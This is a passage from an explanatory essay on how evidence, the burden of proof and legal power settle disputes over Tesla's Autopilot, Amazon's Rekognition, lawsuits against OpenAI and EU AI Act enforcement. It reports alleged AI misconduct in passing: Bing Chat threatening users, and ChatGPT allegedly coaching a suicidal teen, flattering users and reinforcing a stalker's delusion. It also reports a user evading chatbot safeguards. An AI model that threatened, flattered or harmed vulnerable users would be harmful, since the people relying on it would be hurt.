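| Yes | Yes | Both were needed |
| No | No | Something else, or either was enough alone |

The last row covers a case where the recordings would have persuaded any vendor, and the hospital was so important that this vendor would have obeyed it without them. Either the recordings or the hospital's importance would have been enough to produce the same outcome.

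The answers are guesses about events that never happened. They are better when there is a comparable case, like the clinic, or when only one of the two things changed shortly before the outcome changed.

The test shows what decided a dispute, but not who was right. Tesla has far more money and data than most people who sue it over crashes, and it usually blames the driver, sometimes correctly. After a crash killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's Texas home, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the car's Autopilot system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

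### How the burden of proof settles uncertain cases

Someone often has to decide a dispute before the evidence is conclusive. The outcome can then depend entirely on the burden of proof, which is the rule for which side must prove its case and how strongly.

Suppose a product has a serious fault with probability p. Acting, for example by withdrawing the product, costs C whether or not the fault is real, and avoids harm H if it is. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

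p × H > C, or p > C/H

With a cost of 1 and a harm of 4, the threshold for acting is 25%. In the earlier example of a test that may have been contaminated, one fault report left a person 43% sure of a fault. Acting then avoids an expected harm of 1.72 at a cost of 1, so it is clearly worthwhile. But a rule that requires 95% certainty would forbid it, and so would the usual standard in American civil cases, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A 95% threshold makes sense only if the cost of acting is nearly as large as the harm it would avoid.

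At a probability of 43%, critics can't prove to a 95% standard that the product is faulty, and the vendor can't prove to that standard that it is sound. The side with the burden of proof therefore loses, so whoever assigns the burden chooses the winner, perhaps without noticing.

The two sides may also disagree about the threshold because they consider different harms. A withdrawal reduces the vendor's sales, while a fault mostly harms users. Even if both accept the figure of 43%, each may think the other is being unreasonable.

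### Whether to wait for better evidence

The calculation above leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a conclusive test is under way, and L is the harm that a real fault would do before the result arrives. The two options are worth:

act now: 0.43 × 4 − 1 = 0.72

wait, then act only if there is a fault: 0.43 × (4 − L − 1)

Waiting is better if L is below about 1.3, a third of the total harm, because it avoids a withdrawal that turns out to be unnecessary. If the test is slow or nobody is running it, acting now is better.

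Two groups of researchers disagreed in roughly this way over AI regulation. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wrote during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. As an example of weak foundations, they pointed out that American and European rules applied above certain thresholds of computing power, without solid evidence for those thresholds.

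They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. If half of the harm in the example would happen even without the product, withdrawing it avoids a harm of only 2. The threshold then rises to 50%, and a 43% chance of a fault no longer justifies withdrawing it.

Laws are hard to repeal, so a mistaken one may stay in force even after evidence shows it was wrong. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible findings. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted action in the meantime, through more research, more transparency and a way to report harms.

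Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for it will mean missing some risks. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

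Companies also have a reason not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about engineers' emails, because an opposing lawyer could later show a jury that an engineer had noticed a danger. A company that follows such advice will have fewer incriminating records whether or not its product is safe.

To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for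 process regulation, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union at least partly met 14 of these aims, and the United States had put only one in place.

The argument about process rules is strong, but some of the supporting material is weaker. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three calls for more evidence came from the AI debate and which came from people defending tobacco or fossil fuels. The quotations sound alike, but people with honest doubts ask for more evidence in much the same words, so readers can infer little about motives from the resemblance. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement had industry ties that it didn't disclose. That was a real failing (a 2025 follow-up by much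 the same group did list such ties), but it doesn't affect the reasoning about marginal risk, which anyone can check. They also call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible" without measuring it.

The positions have since moved closer. By mid-2025 leading supporters of evidence-based policy were asking governments to make AI companies disclose more, and to protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. The main remaining disagreement is how strong the evidence must be before a government bans or restricts something.

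### Rekognition and pressure from outside

No law required Amazon to respond when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of its face-analysis software, Rekognition, in January 2019. They had tested how well commercial programs identified the gender of African and European politicians in photographs. Rekognition misidentified the gender of 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

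Raji and Buolamwini retested Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii after an earlier audit had named them, and all three had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%. This suggests that public evidence can lead a company to correct a fault that is embarrassing and fairly cheap to fix, although the companies might have improved their software anyway.

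Amazon disputed the audit, saying that the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. The second point was correct, and it limits what the audit can show about false arrests. But Amazon also cited its own test, which had found no false matches among a million faces at a confidence threshold of 99%. That test measured matching, so it couldn't rebut a finding about gender. Police also didn't necessarily use that threshold. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Rekognition's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold.

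In spring 2019, dozens of AI researchers asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. That May, its shareholders rejected a proposal to stop sales to governments, with about 2% of votes in favour. On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use. It didn't mention the audit in the announcement, but said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules.

The evidence had changed only a little in those 17 months. A large US government study had found racial disparities in many companies' face-matching software, but Amazon hadn't submitted its own for testing. Political pressure, however, had grown sharply after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25. Protests had spread across the country, and IBM had announced on June 8 that it was leaving the facial recognition business. The timing suggests that Amazon would have kept selling to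 police without this pressure.

It is harder to say whether the protests would have been enough without the audit. Many opponents of police face recognition also objected to accurate systems, because those make mass surveillance easier. But the audit had given them a specific product to name and a number to quote.

Congress didn't pass the rules, and in 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. In 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition. Amazon replied that the software has many uses besides comparing faces and that the company hadn't relaxed the moratorium. Since Amazon wrote the moratorium, it decides what counts as a breach.

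### Tesla's crash data and the Benavides verdict

A court can order a company to hand over records and can impose an outcome the company doesn't want. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much these powers can achieve, though the result in that case still depended a lot on luck.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. "I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told police, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

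In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, a technician gave him a drive and said its contents were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

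By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the computer, and that October a hacker known as greentheonly found the snapshot within minutes on a copy of the computer's contents. He also found Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, although an engineer's testimony suggested that someone had probably deleted the central copy.

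The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because another copy of the data had survived in police storage. Tesla has since tightened its controls, and greentheonly says he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

Both sides then claimed the snapshot helped them. It showed the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said this proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. A car going 62 miles an hour covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, which is very little time for someone looking for a phone. But a driver watching the road should have reacted earlier, to the stop sign.

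In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla claims that a pre-trial agreement caps the punitive damages at three times the compensation.

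Evidence and power both seem to have mattered. A family with the same evidence but no access to a court could hardly have made Tesla pay anything. It is less clear which evidence persuaded the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, jurors may have responded partly to Tesla's conduct, and not only to what the snapshot showed about the car. A second jury that saw the same video but didn't hear how the plaintiffs had obtained it might decide differently.

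Bloom found no "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, though she made it pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says instead that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but it appears to mix up two cases. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* sought sanctions under federal rules, as the heading of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* shows. The October order that CleanTechnica (2025) quotes applied Florida's state rules. In that other case, Tesla handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025, more than a year and a half after the court had ordered it to produce documents.

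The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to reverse the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes a serious case. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Under Florida law, a product is judged by the technology of the year it was made, and these features weren't standard in 2019. The automatic braking could also make a car stop for dangers that don't exist and cause a crash behind it. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and according to the brief, no car of that year would have saved his victims. If companies have to pay when a reckless driver defeats a safety feature, they may stop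 offering such features.

What buyers expect from a car depends partly on what its maker tells them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 advertising video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage later turned out to be staged.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut Tesla's bill from $243 million to about $172 million. Electrek reports that about three weeks before the brief, the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee received $25,000 from a group tied to a firm that lobbies for Tesla. Nobody has shown that the money was connected to the brief, and the judges can assess its legal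 arguments without trusting the Florida attorney general.

If the court accepts the Chamber's argument about design, the recovered snapshot will hardly matter to that part of the case, because the law wouldn't have required the missing features, regardless of what the cameras recorded.

Most such cases never reach this stage. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement that September. A company may settle because its evidence is bad or because a trial is expensive, so outsiders can't infer much from a settlement alone.

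### Raine v. OpenAI and the sealed chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, quoting parts of his conversations with ChatGPT to support their claim that it had coached him.

OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's side accuses OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns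 about flattery and safety.

Both sides could be quoting accurately. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, so neither the excerpts nor OpenAI's count can replace the whole record. A history of suicidal thoughts makes another cause more plausible, but a bad reply is also most likely to harm a user with that history. Whether he disguised his intentions affects how much ChatGPT could have recognised. Breaking the terms of use may affect who is legally responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether the replies contributed to his death.

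OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats. It said it had given the court the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive, which meant the judge could read them but the public couldn't. On December 17 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision. The family's choice weakens the privacy argument for keeping the rest secret, although the chats may also mention other people.

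Sealing the transcripts shouldn't change the verdict, since the court sees the same evidence either way. But until they are public, journalists and researchers can't check whether the excerpts or the count of 100 gives a fairer picture, and other families can't compare the transcripts with their own records.

On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families' lawsuits in San Francisco, which were still testing whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Anyone with the chats can check that number, but it is much harder to show how the conversations affected Mathias.

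Other claims depend on records that only the company has. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman's allegation that OpenAI shut down her stalker's account over possible mass-casualty weapons activity, and that its safety staff reviewed and restored the account the next day. OpenAI's logs should show whether the allegation is true.

A court may decide a dispute without examining the logs. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. At this stage, judges generally assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether they would support a valid legal claim. If OpenAI wins on those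 terms, the court will have decided the dispute on a legal rule before anyone weighed the evidence about ChatGPT.

### What regulators can compel

Regulators don't have to wait for an injured person to sue. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, the same official who later supported Tesla, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the university shooting. In October eight other state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints are therefore far from eight independent judgements about ChatGPT. But the states filed separately, so several courts can order OpenAI to produce records.

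Some agencies can obtain evidence but can't order changes based on it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Texas crash, can obtain a vehicle's data and publish its findings, but it can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall. According to Electrek, the agency has opened an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Teslas, a late stage before a possible recall.

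Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and make vendors act on what it finds. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a vendor. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the vendor to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

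The Commission can fine a vendor up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also impose these fines on vendors that refuse access or supply misleading information, so a vendor can be fined for withholding evidence even if its model turns out to be safe.

The Act exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether the Act covers an accident during a vendor's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

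A regulator also can't obtain a record that nobody made. The Act reduces this problem by requiring vendors to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested their models. But a complaint that a chatbot was worse in February is still hard to investigate in December if the vendor has deleted the logs and replaced the model.
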